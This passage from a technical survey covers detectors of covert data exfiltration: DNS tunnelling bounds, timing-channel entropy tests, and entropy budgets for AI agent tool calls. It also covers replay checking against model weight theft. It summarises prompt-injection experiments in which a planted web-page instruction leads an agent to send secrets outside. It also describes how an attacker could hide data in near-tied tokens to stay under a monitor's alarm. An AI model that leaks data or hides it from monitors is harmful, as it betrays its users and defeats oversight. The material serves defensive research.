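| Per-query isolation forest | 3 found, 119 false | 2 found, 19 false | 0 found, 0 false |
| Compressed size | 3 found, 84 false | 3 found, 11 false | 2 found, 1 false |

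The per-query method measures entropy, among other things, and can in theory stop a leak at the first request. But a single query contains little evidence, and the method found nothing at the strictest setting. The two methods that add up information over time did best. But the test had only three exfiltration domains, so each detection changes the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

The most realistic trial used 255 billion real queries that Ozery and colleagues collected over three weeks in early 2023, with no inserted attacks. The length method raised 17 alarms, of which 15 were false. Manual checks confirmed the other two. One came from a security company's software for rehearsing data theft, and the other from a commercial service that tunnels connections through DNS. The per-domain isolation forest found the same two domains with 31 false alarms, and the compression method found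 them with 17 false alarms.

Even these small numbers depended on the lists of trusted domains. One list contained a million popular websites, and the other contained every domain that triggered an alarm during a trial period that Ozery and colleagues assumed to be free of attacks. A leak to a popular service would therefore raise no alarm, nor would one already under way during the trial period. Many agents also send their legitimate tool calls to popular services, so a gateway that copied this approach would exempt much of the traffic it needs to inspect.

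### Information in the timing of packets

Ozery and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines only the names, while a sender could also encode data in the timing of queries. To find such a covert timing channel, a detector has to test the delays between packets instead of their contents.

In *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004), Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built a simple channel of this kind and looked for ways to detect it. One of their tests measured how much the delays vary within successive groups of packets. In normal traffic this variation changes over time as users start and stop working, but a program that encodes data by a fixed rule keeps it nearly constant.

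A later article, *IP covert channel detection* by Cabuk, Shields and Brodley, added a compressibility test. The detector writes the delays as text and compresses it. A simple timing channel repeats a few delays, so its record shrinks much more than that of normal traffic. High compressibility is the warning sign here, whereas a leak detector for files flags data that won't compress. The result also depends on how coarsely the detector rounds the delays, because tiny variations can make a repeated delay look new each time. Keidel, Wendzel and colleagues later built a shared testbed for such detectors, described in *WoDiCoF*, and used it to re-examine an algorithm that Cabuk and colleagues had published in 2009.

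A first-order entropy test on a series of delays uses only how often each delay occurs, just as measured entropy does with characters. A higher-order test measures how well the previous delays predict the next one. If short and long delays strictly alternate, each kind makes up half of the total, so the first-order entropy is 1 bit, the same as for fair coin tosses. But each delay determines the next, so the conditional entropy is zero.

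Gianvecchio and Wang (2011), in *An Entropy-Based Approach to Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, combined the two kinds of test. For the higher-order test they sorted the delays into five ranges, each containing a fifth of normal traffic, and counted patterns of consecutive ranges. This runs into the familiar problem of too little data. Long patterns usually occur only once in a sample, so each appears to predict its next delay perfectly, and the conditional entropy falls towards zero even for random data. Gianvecchio and Wang used a correction from medical research on heart and brain signals:

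```
CCE(m) = H(m) − H(m−1) + u(m) × H(1)
```

Here H(m) is the entropy of patterns of m delays, and u(m) is the share of those patterns that occur only once. As the patterns get longer, the first part of the formula shrinks and the correction grows. The test takes the smallest value over all lengths as its estimate. With five ranges, the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which would mean earlier delays don't help predict the next. For the first-order test, Gianvecchio and Wang used 65,536 ranges, because finer ranges show the overall distribution more precisely.

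Gianvecchio and Wang tested samples of 2,000 packets and set each alarm threshold to flag about 1% of normal traffic. They also ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and Cabuk and colleagues' variation test. The table gives the share of samples each test detected for three kinds of channel: one with a simple fixed encoding, one that reuses real delays in a different order, and one that imitates normal delays with a statistical model.

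| Test | What it examines | Simple channel | Reordered real delays | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Distribution of delays | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| First-order entropy | Distribution of delays | 100% | 2% | 55% |
| Variation between groups | Changes over time | 54% | 4% | 2% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | Order of delays | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The reordered delays had the same distribution as normal traffic, so the two tests of distribution detected almost none of them. But each delay in normal traffic depends partly on the ones before it, and reordering destroys that dependence, so the corrected conditional entropy rose from an average of 1.96 bits to 2.22, close to its maximum. The sender made the same mistake as the weather agent that matched the overall split between Celsius and Fahrenheit but not each user's habits.

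The channel based on a statistical model departed from normal in the opposite direction. It averaged 1.16 bits, so its delays were more predictable than usual. A defender who doesn't know the type of channel therefore has to set both a lower and an upper threshold, whereas the published detection rates use only the threshold that suits each channel. Running both entropy tests with all their thresholds could raise the false positive rate from 1% to about 3%. This estimate is rough because Gianvecchio and Wang used only 100 samples of normal traffic, so each false alarm adds a full percentage point.

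The variation test did poorly because normal traffic is uneven. Its scores for normal samples averaged about 36, with a standard deviation of about 37, so any threshold loose enough to pass them also passed most of the hidden channels. *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017) examined detection features across ten published techniques, so results for three channels cover only part of the problem.

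Timing tests also need more events than most agents produce. At about three packets a second, 2,000 packets take around 11 minutes. An agent that makes one tool call a minute would need more than 33 hours to produce as many delays, and its pattern of calls could change several times as it moves between tasks. A gateway could more simply add small random delays to outgoing calls. Gianvecchio and Wang note that this reduces the capacity of a timing channel but slows the system down. A short wait could be acceptable for many tool calls, particularly those that already wait for a person's approval.

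## Experiments on AI agents and model servers

Researchers have only recently begun to test leak detectors on AI agents, and their experiments are much smaller than the DNS studies. Most test filters that look for known secrets or text with a suspicious meaning. *Silent Egress*, by researchers at eBay, also tested an entropy rule.

### An entropy rule with nothing to block

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with about 7 billion parameters. In every run, a user asked it to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to send a secret to an outside address. The researchers varied where the instruction appeared, whether the link went through redirects, and whether the secret was sent in one piece or several. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

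The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked normal. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view in the model's input and the model had only minimal instructions.

A separate experiment compared defences on one combination, again with 30 runs each:

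| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore commands in web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy rule | 0% | 0% |

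The entropy rule was set to block any value in a web address that was longer than 10 characters and scored above 4.0 bits per character. No data got out, but the agent never tried to send any, so the 30 runs don't measure how many leaks the rule would detect. The list of permitted domains stopped all 30 attempts to send data, which is much better evidence, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a destination outside the list.

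The drop from 30 attempts to none is too large to be chance. *Silent Egress* suggests that the model avoids high-entropy values when such a filter is active. But the model would need some information about the filter to do that, and the published description of the rule mentions only blocking. Comparing a filter that the model's instructions mention with one that they don't would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such comparison.

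The keyword filter's result is also puzzling. The researchers suggest that it triggered in only 23% of runs because the model sometimes encoded or reworded the secret. Secrets that got past the filter this way should have reached the attacker's server, but none did. An unreported difference in the setup, or in how the software counted attempts, could explain both results.

The paper's own example of a secret would have passed the entropy rule. The key `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` has 20 characters, with three Es, three underscores and no other repeats:

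```
H = log₂ 20 − (2 × 3 × log₂ 3) / 20  ≈  3.85
```

The researchers put typical keys at 4.5 to 5.5 bits per character. Short strings have low scores, so a value needs at least 23 characters to reach 4.5 and at least 17 to exceed 4.0. The rule therefore can't block values of 11 to 16 characters, although its stated minimum length suggests that it covers them.

The rule would also block some ordinary writing. The note to Maria scores 4.20, so an agent that put the same sentence in a web address, perhaps as a search query, would trigger the rule. *Silent Egress* doesn't report how often legitimate requests trigger it. The paper's false positive rate of zero means only that the agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

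### Secrets split across requests

In half of the 480 runs, the planted instruction told the agent to send the secret in pieces. This made the attack less reliable. The attacker's server received something in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret in one piece.

Splitting the secret also reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data, which the researchers call Leak@1, from 97% to 26%. A filter that inspects each request separately would therefore miss most of these leaks. Measuring entropy can't help with pieces this small, because four characters score at most 2 bits per character and are too short for the rule to apply. The researchers did not run their keyword and entropy filters on split secrets, so neither filter has a measured detection rate for them.

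For split secrets, the paper reports 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. Leak@3 is supposed to count runs in which sensitive data appears in any of the first three requests, so it should include every run that Leak@1 counts and can't be lower. One of the figures must be wrong or follow a different definition. The Leak@1 figure is probably more reliable, because it agrees with the average of the separate results for each combination.

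### Content scanning in other agent studies

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) studied slow leaks of passwords and keys in an agent's written replies. They created 50 conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight turns per conversation leaking a small part of a secret. Searching each reply for the secret caught none of these leaks. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies unsafe text, caught 12% when it judged each turn separately.

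A running total of the scores from each turn caught 90% of leaks, typically around the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless replies. A trained model scores each reply by comparing how well it fits the real secret and 16 decoys. The score for one turn can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, and the system blocks a reply when the total reaches 10 bits. It therefore needs at least three turns to act, and most of the leaks it missed were in conversations that ended early.

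Unlike an entropy test, this method requires knowing which secret to protect, so it can detect small pieces of that secret even when they don't look random. Chauhan and Revankar call the result preliminary because the test set was small and they wrote it themselves. They also left out tool-call arguments, which they describe as a severe blind spot because agents often use keys there instead of in their replies.

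Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, examined the tool calls themselves, training detectors on recorded agent sessions from two research benchmarks. Software converted up to 512 characters of each call's arguments, and up to 512 of each response, into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The detectors judged each session after it had finished.

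On the first benchmark, one of the best detectors found 93% of the attacked sessions and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. On the second, similar detectors found 60% to 65% of the attacked sessions and flagged 21% to 31% of the harmless ones. Most attacks on the first benchmark changed both the arguments and the tools' responses. When an attack changed only the arguments, which is closer to smuggling, one detector found 37% of 57 attacked sessions. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single file path or identifier may change the text too little to stand out from normal variation.

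These attacks mostly substituted one value for another, so the 37% doesn't measure how well hidden payloads are detected. The study does show that a test can easily overstate a detector's performance. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Zavrak ensured that no task appeared in both the training and test data, the score fell to 0.64.

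A detector can also look for a suspicious sequence of actions, such as reading stored information and then sending an email. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested such a detector on harmless sessions with 13 models. The agent had to recall relevant information and email a status update to its team. The detector flagged 52% to 58% of sessions in three of the four settings and none in the fourth. A theft and an ordinary update involve the same operations and differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector did not use.

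Safety filters and data-loss prevention software look for forbidden content or known secrets. Neither checks whether a harmless-looking message contains a hidden one, as *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out.

### Cumulative entropy budgets

One way to catch secrets split across requests is to add up the entropy of everything an agent sends. Waldrep, who develops the open-source gateway Pipelock, describes how it does this in *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key*. By default, each session has a budget of 4,096 bits in any five-minute period. Pipelock identifies a session by the agent's name and network address, and the agent can't get a new budget by switching from web requests to tool calls.

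Waldrep says that the budget allows about 500 characters of random data and that normal traffic stays well below it. Whether the second claim is true depends on how the software counts entropy. If it multiplies measured entropy by length, the note to Maria uses 311 bits, and the fourteenth such note within five minutes would exceed the budget. A single email of about 1,000 characters would also exceed it, as would the attached PDF. A 32-byte key in Base64 would use about a twentieth of the budget, so the method is better suited to limiting large leaks than to detecting the theft of one key.

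Pipelock also joins recent pieces of outgoing data and searches the result for known types of credentials, such as cloud access keys. This can catch a key split across several requests if the pieces are unencoded and arrive within the five-minute window. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* reports that the gateway has 48 credential patterns and separately checks the entropy of web-address paths and subdomains.

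Waldrep calls the entropy total a medium-confidence signal, because legitimate code, login tokens and random identifiers can also use up the budget. Waldrep says the default action is therefore to warn, although the post's sample configuration sets the entropy budget to block. The post gives no measured detection or false positive rates.

### False positives on real tool calls

No public study appears to measure how often an entropy, compression or distributional test flags real, legitimate tool calls. Zhang and Pei recommend limits on the entropy of web-address values but did not test them.

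The closest figure is the 1.2% false positive rate from the AEGIS trial. Yuan and colleagues took the trial's harmless calls from what they call "production-like workflows", including database queries, file reads and requests to other services. But AEGIS uses fixed patterns, so we can't infer from its error rate how an entropy threshold would perform. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only six false alarms, and the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

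A useful test would need to include legitimate calls that look suspicious. *MIRAGE* (2026), which studies how models behave internally when they encode data, has 45 harmless scenarios, 15 of which involve legitimate encoding, such as converting a public key to Base64. Some of the scenarios were written by researchers and the rest by a language model, so the share that involves encoding doesn't show how common such tasks are in practice.

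A detector's false positive rate on one kind of text can be a very misleading guide to its rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for prompt injection in the results tools return to an agent. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30% and 67% of harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks. Its false alarms would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first benchmark, while another detector would have stopped none.

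These detectors examine incoming text and don't measure randomness, so their error rates don't apply to outgoing calls. But a defender who sets an entropy threshold on emails could run into the same problem with structured data.

### Replay checking

A content test compares a message with normal traffic in general. Someone who runs the language model can sometimes detect smuggled data much better by calculating what the model should have written.

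A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number decides which one it uses. Suppose the model gives "Tuesday" a 60% chance and "Wednesday" 40%. In one common method, a random number below 0.6 selects "Tuesday" and a higher one selects "Wednesday". The software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who repeats the process with the same model, input, settings and seed should therefore get nearly the same text.

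In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. They consider an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model and hides parts of the weights in the model's ordinary responses. According to their summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic already limits uploads to slow such a theft. But a provider can't cut off the model's responses, because customers are paying for them.

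In the proposed system, a trusted log records every input, output and seed. A separate server reruns a random selection of responses and checks for tokens that don't match. This takes less computation than generating the text again, because the second server has the complete response and can calculate the probabilities for every position in one pass.

The match is not perfect even on an honest server. Computers round numbers during calculations, and different hardware loads can change the order of those calculations. If the random number in the example above is 0.59999, a tiny rounding difference can turn "Tuesday" into "Wednesday". Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could vary in this way.

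An attacker can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. If 2% of the positions in a 500-token response have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, those ten positions allow 2¹⁰ possible responses, which can carry at most 10 bits. This calculation is simplified, and an attacker might find inputs that produce more near-ties. The method is powerful because the perfectly secure messages in Cachin's theory need ordinary traffic to vary, and a known seed removes almost all of that variation.

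To decide which tokens to accept, the checker estimates how likely each one is if the only differences come from small numerical errors. It labels likely tokens safe, unlikely tokens suspicious if the model ranked them among its top choices, and all others dangerous. The scoring method comes from *DiFR*, where it was designed to let providers and their customers verify that a server was running a model correctly. Rinberg and colleagues report that the method can recognise, within 300 tokens, a model whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

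They tested their system on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using four models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, an attacker using only tokens the checker would accept could send less than 0.5% of the information otherwise possible. That would slow a theft at least 200-fold, from about a day to more than 200 days in their example.

The false positive rate is less clear because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). Software faults may also trigger some alarms, which Rinberg and colleagues count as an advantage because the system can help engineers find bugs.

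### Adding up evidence from many responses

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single response looks unusual. Testing each response separately and raising an alarm when one fails doesn't solve this, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses has about a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 250 of them.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine the evidence while limiting false alarms. On an honest server, between 41% and 87% of responses contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of exfiltration. These honest mismatches usually occur when two tokens are nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious if the expected token was far ahead of the alternatives.

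The method therefore uses 125 honest responses to set seven thresholds for how far ahead the expected token was. For each threshold, it records whether a response contains at least one mismatch with a lead that large. It uses another 125 honest responses to measure how often honest responses exceed each threshold, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q.

Each threshold has an evidence score that starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies the score by:

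```
1 + λ (A − q)
```

Here A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value λ works like the size of a bet. The monitor chooses it using only earlier responses, and sets it to 0 unless mismatches have been more common than q.

Suppose that q is 10% and λ is set to its maximum permitted value, 0.5/q = 5. A response with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. If the server is honest and mismatches occur in exactly 10% of responses, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If a tampered server produces mismatches more often, the score can rise quickly. Five mismatches in a row would multiply it by about 5,000.

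The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm when the result reaches 200. A theorem by Jean Ville shows that a score of this kind has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 on an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that one of their estimates of q is too low, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

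This guarantee holds only while the honest sample remains representative. A change in the users' prompts, the hardware or the software can make mismatches more common and invalidate the guarantee. The server must also be honest when the defender collects the sample.

The experiments tested four models against two kinds of attacker. The less informed attacker couldn't see the random numbers that determined the expected tokens, so it sometimes changed tokens where mismatches are rare in honest output. The monitor detected this attacker in all 1,000 simulated sequences for every model, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. It raised no false alarms in the matching honest sequences.

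The better informed attacker could calculate the expected tokens and confined its changes to near-ties. This reduced the amount of data it could send but made it much harder to detect. The table shows the rate of the hidden data and the share of sequences in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses:

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
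| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits per token: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits per token: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models send each token through only some of their internal networks. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, which made it easier for the attacker to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences may change which networks the model uses, but four models are too few to establish the cause.

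The 1,000 sequences in each test were also reshuffles of the same 250 responses, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the 1% limit comes from the proof and depends on its assumptions.

The researchers also tried the token labels from Rinberg and colleagues, flagging a sequence as soon as one token was labeled dangerous. This policy flagged at least 98% of the honest sequences and none from the less informed attacker, whose changed tokens were always among the model's top choices. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results from many tokens, so the comparison shows that this simple policy is weak, but not that replay checking is weak in general.

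The harm a slow leak can do depends on how much data the attacker wants. At the highest rate in the table for Qwen3-30B-A3B, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. But the 250 responses in that test contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to carry eight 32-byte keys, and the monitor never raised an alarm.

### Tampered servers and misled agents

Replay checking can cover tool calls because a model generates them as tokens, like any other text. If a compromised server changes an argument after the model generates it, the logged call won't match the replay.

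Replay doesn't help when the agent has been misled. Suppose a web page gets an agent to email a customer list to an attacker. The page is part of the model's input, so an honest server with the same input and seed will reproduce the email token for token. The attacks in *Silent Egress* were of this kind, and even a perfect replay system would have missed all of them.

The same problem arises with a model that someone altered before the organisation installed it. If the checking server uses the same altered copy, it will reproduce the leak. A defender who had a clean copy could use it to expose the difference. Rinberg and colleagues similarly note that their work doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Replay also can't detect a malicious tool that sends data out after receiving a normal call.

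Most organisations couldn't run the check themselves, because it requires the model's weights, the seeds and a trusted record of every input and output. A company that rents access to a model usually doesn't have the weights, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the check.

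## Field measurements of DNS: using compression to limit what could have leaked

A compromised computer could send one bit a day by looking up one of two names at the same domain. Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, use this example to show that nobody can recognise every hidden message by inspecting single DNS queries. They therefore ask what is the most information a stream of queries could have carried, whether or not the queries look random. An organisation using their method picks a daily limit, such as 4 kB (4,096 bytes), and its analysts investigate only the streams that could have exceeded it.

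### How the procedure works

1. The software groups a day's queries by client, meaning the computer that sent them, and by registered domain. Lookups of `a.example.com` and `b.example.com` from one computer go into the same group because the domain's owner can read both.
2. It splits each group into three sequences: the names, the types of record requested and the intervals between queries. A sender could hide data in any of them.
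3. It compresses each sequence with three ordinary programs, gzip, bzip2 and ppmd. It also tries a second version of the sequence, which lists every different entry once and replaces the queries with numbers that point to the list.
4. It keeps the smallest result for each sequence and adds the three together.
5. If the total is below the limit, the software ignores the group. Otherwise, it passes the domain to an analyst.

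The numbered version in step 3 helps when a computer looks up a few names repeatedly. The queries "foo, bar, bar, foo, bar" become 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 plus a list of two names, and a long series of small numbers compresses well.

Estimating how much the timing of queries could leak requires an assumption about how precisely the recipient can measure it. At one query a second and a precision of one millisecond, the intervals between queries could carry about 108 kB a day. Network delays make the intervals harder to measure precisely, so Paxson and colleagues rounded them to 10 milliseconds. They based this on measurements from about 250,000 internet addresses, where the delay typically varied by 32 milliseconds over ten queries. For a quarter of the addresses, it varied by less than 10 milliseconds, so the assumption may be too optimistic for computers with very steady connections.

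DNS treats `foo` and `FoO` as the same name but usually passes the capitals on, so each letter's case can carry an extra bit, which the procedure counts. Some DNS servers scramble the capitals to protect against forged replies. Scrambling destroys any message hidden in the capitals, so Paxson and colleagues converted queries from those servers to lower case.

### Why the estimate cannot be too low

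Lossless compression lets someone rebuild the full sequence of queries from the compressed file, including any message in them, however the sender encoded it. The size of the compressed file therefore limits how much information the queries can hold. For example, an encrypted payload of 5,000 bytes has practically no chance of compressing to less than 4,096 bytes.

The procedure can safely keep the smallest result because each result is an upper estimate, so the smallest is the most accurate. Strictly, the file would also have to record which method produced each result, but that takes less than two bytes in all.

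Paxson and colleagues checked the estimates against leaks of known size. They sent a compressed file of 99,438 bytes through the tunnelling program Iodine, and the estimate was 11% too high, mostly because the tunnel added its own headers. They also wrote test programs that hid a 10,000-byte file in repeated names, record types or timing, and the estimates for these were 5% to 11% too high.

They describe the procedure as "free from false negatives". If a client sends more than the limit to one domain in a day, through names, types or timing, the measured total will also exceed the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller leaks, data in DNS replies or domains that an analyst has already approved. The analyst may also mistake a real leak for a legitimate service, especially if the sender imitates one. Rinberg and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for replay checking, under which a thief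 who hides data in a model's responses either gets caught or stays below a known rate.

### Ordinary queries that already look hidden

Paxson and colleagues applied the procedure to 230 billion lookups. Logs from an industrial research laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a supercomputer centre identified individual clients. The Berkeley logs covered seven and a half years. The other data came from a university campus, a server for several Chinese universities and a shared feed dominated by one large US internet provider. These sources mostly combined lookups from many clients, so Paxson and colleagues used a limit of 10 kB for them to keep their workload manageable.

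Legitimate traffic contained many long, unreadable names. On one day in 2011, the Berkeley laboratory's computers sent about 35 million queries, and 76,523 of them had at least 100 characters before the registered domain. The antivirus company Sophos, the music service Spotify and the backup service CrashPlan all sent long strings of letters and digits that an outsider couldn't interpret. In an interview for Corelight's *Detecting DNS Covert Channels in the Wild (Part 2)* (2026), Paxson called the Sophos queries "gobbledygook" and said that people accept them because they trust the company. An entropy-based DNS detector has the same difficulty with these services.

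Adding up the lengths of the names would have produced 200 times as many alarms as compression did at the same limit. Counting each different name only once would have produced five times as many as compression, and would have missed messages sent by repeating a few names.

### How filtering kept the workload small

Compressing every group three ways would take a lot of computing, so the procedure first discards queries that can't matter. These are the figures for one day at the industrial laboratory:

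| Step | Queries removed | Domains removed |
|---|---|---|
| Skip queries that the local DNS server answered from memory | 41 million | 0 |
| Skip the organisation's own and closely related domains, and invalid names | 1.5 million | 41 |
| Skip domains whose quick estimate is below 4 kB | 1.8 million | About 65,000 |
| Skip domains whose compressed size is below 4 kB | 78,000 | 34 |
| Skip domains that an analyst has already approved | 185,000 | 11 |
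| Left to investigate | 4,089 | 1 |

A query that the local server answers from memory never reaches the domain's owner, so it can't carry data out. The quick estimate for names needs only three totals:

```
bytes  =  C + L × log₂(D) / 8
```

Here L is the number of lookups, D the number of different names and C the combined length of those names. If a computer makes 500 lookups of 20 different names totalling 240 characters, the estimate is 240 + 270 = 510 bytes. Similar formulas cover record types and timing. These estimates are deliberately too high, so a domain whose estimate is below the limit can't have received more than the limit. Excluding such domains left only 46 to compress.

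Ozery and colleagues object that the method is unsuitable for running on the DNS server itself because it must store and compress a whole day of queries, but a separate monitoring computer can handle it. Paxson and colleagues built a version that raises an alarm as soon as a total crosses the limit, and it processed a day of 70 million queries in 28 minutes with 4.5 GB of memory.

The list of approved domains accounts for much of the low long-run workload. The industrial laboratory had 16 domains to investigate in its first week, but about two a week after that. The Berkeley laboratory went from five in the first week to about one a week, and the supercomputer centre from three to about one every seven weeks. The paper bases its figure of one to two investigations a week at 4 kB per day on these rates.

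Analysts could dismiss many alarms from the domain name alone. They could dismiss alarms about Google's domains, for example, because an attacker who controlled Google's DNS servers would be a far more serious problem than a hidden message. But once a domain is on the list of exempt domains, nothing limits what a client can send to it. Paxson said in the Corelight interview that an organisation could also skip the first round of checks and assume that all existing heavy users of DNS are harmless. That would save work but permanently exempt any leak that had already started.

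### What the alarms turned out to be

The procedure found 59 confirmed tunnels, and the researchers did not identify any of them as data theft. Staff at the Berkeley laboratory had set up two of them to get free internet access at paid Wi-Fi hotspots. The other 57 were in the feed dominated by the internet provider. Of these, 42 belonged to a company that helps people avoid censorship, and 10 to a company that offered free Wi-Fi through tunnelling. The last five used Iodine for unknown reasons.

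At the three organisations with client-level logs, the procedure flagged 833 domains over several years. Two were the staff tunnels, and four had links to malware or appeared on lists of malicious sites. The researchers could not explain 41. Nearly all the others were legitimate services, reverse lookups of internet addresses or faulty configurations, including one case with more than 60,000 lookups of 33 names. A large volume of information is therefore weak evidence of theft by itself, but with only one or two alarms a week, an analyst has time to investigate each.

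The logs can't confirm the guarantee against missed leaks, because nobody knows how many real leaks they contain. The guarantee rests on the argument about reversible compression and on the tests with known files.

### Bulk theft and small secrets

A limit of 4 kB a day has very different effects on a large database and a single key. Suppose a thief wants a customer database that takes up one gigabyte after compression, or a 32-byte encryption key:

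```
1,000,000,000 / 4,096  ≈  244,000 days, or about 670 years
           32 / 4,096  ≈  0.8% of one day's allowance
```

A single client sending to a single domain could not leak the database. One day's allowance could hold the key 128 times, and most passwords are shorter than the key. A sentence saying that the Leeds office will close in March would fit in one query.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. At the industrial laboratory, cutting it from 4,096 to 256 bytes would have increased the analysts' workload about 50-fold, and 256 bytes is still enough for eight keys. Paxson and colleagues found that the workload was roughly proportional to the limit raised to the power of −1.38. If that trend continued down to 32 bytes, the laboratory would have about 1,600 domains to investigate every week. Even then, a thief could send the key in two halves on different days.

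The limit also applies separately to each pair of client and domain. A thief with 100 compromised computers and 10 domains would have 1,000 pairs, enough to send about 4 MB a day and steal the database in eight months. Paxson and colleagues suggest measuring everything a client sends to all domains together, but they did not test this. They had some hope of finding groups of clients in merged logs like the campus's, but thought a leak spread over many clients and domains might be extremely hard to detect.

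### Discounting what a web request was expected to contain

General compressors remove repetition, but much of a web request is predictable for other reasons. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends an address that the previous page supplied, along with details such as its version and preferred language. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, Borders and Prakash proposed predicting the request a normal browser would send and counting only the differences from it. They developed the idea further in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009). Borders's 2009 patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, describes the calculation and tests in detail.

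Suppose a page has 64 links and the user clicks one. The request may be about 1,000 bytes long, but for a monitor that has seen the page, the only new information is which link the user chose and when. The method counts 2 bits for the kind of link, log₂ 64 = 6 bits for the choice and, if the last request was less than three seconds ago, 6 bits for the timing. The total is 14 bits, or less than two bytes. If the address doesn't exactly match a known link, the method adds the size of the changes needed to turn a similar link into the one sent. It counts data hidden in a cookie or another header the same way.

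Borders tested this on 507,505 requests that ten people made over 30 days:

| Method | Average size per request |
|---|---|
| Full request | 980 bytes |
| Without standard headers | 243 bytes |
| Compressed with gzip, using all earlier traffic | 132 bytes |
| Without expected content | 15.8 bytes |

On these averages, each person sent about 1.7 MB of requests a day, of which the method counted about 27 kB. A 100 kB leak would equal only 6% of the raw traffic but nearly four times the counted amount. When Borders inserted a leak of that size into a day of browsing, it was barely visible in the raw traffic but stood out clearly once the expected content was removed. Small secrets can still leak undetected, because 27 kB has room for more than 800 encryption keys.

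The 15.8-byte average excludes the bodies of webmail requests, which Borders ignored to protect users' privacy. The method is least useful for free text like this. Borders and Prakash chose web requests partly because the protocol determines so much of their content, but most of an email is text that can't be predicted from any protocol.

Scripts also caused trouble, because many websites use them to add a random number to an address so the browser won't reuse an old copy of a page. The monitor can't predict that number, so it has to count the number in full. Borders suggests that a trusted central service could supply the random numbers, which would let the monitor discount them. Recorded seeds help in replay checking for the same reason.

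### What a limit on tool calls would depend on

The DNS limit is practical because ordinary lookups carry so little information. On the day shown above, the quick estimate alone cleared nearly all of the 65,000 domains. Legitimate tool calls can carry much more, and the PDF sent to Maria could exceed 4 kB by itself. A defender would have to know how much information an organisation's normal calls carry to each recipient in a day, and no one appears to have published such a measurement. We therefore can't tell whether Pipelock's default budget of 4,096 bits per five minutes, or about 147 kB a day for each session, is generous or strict.

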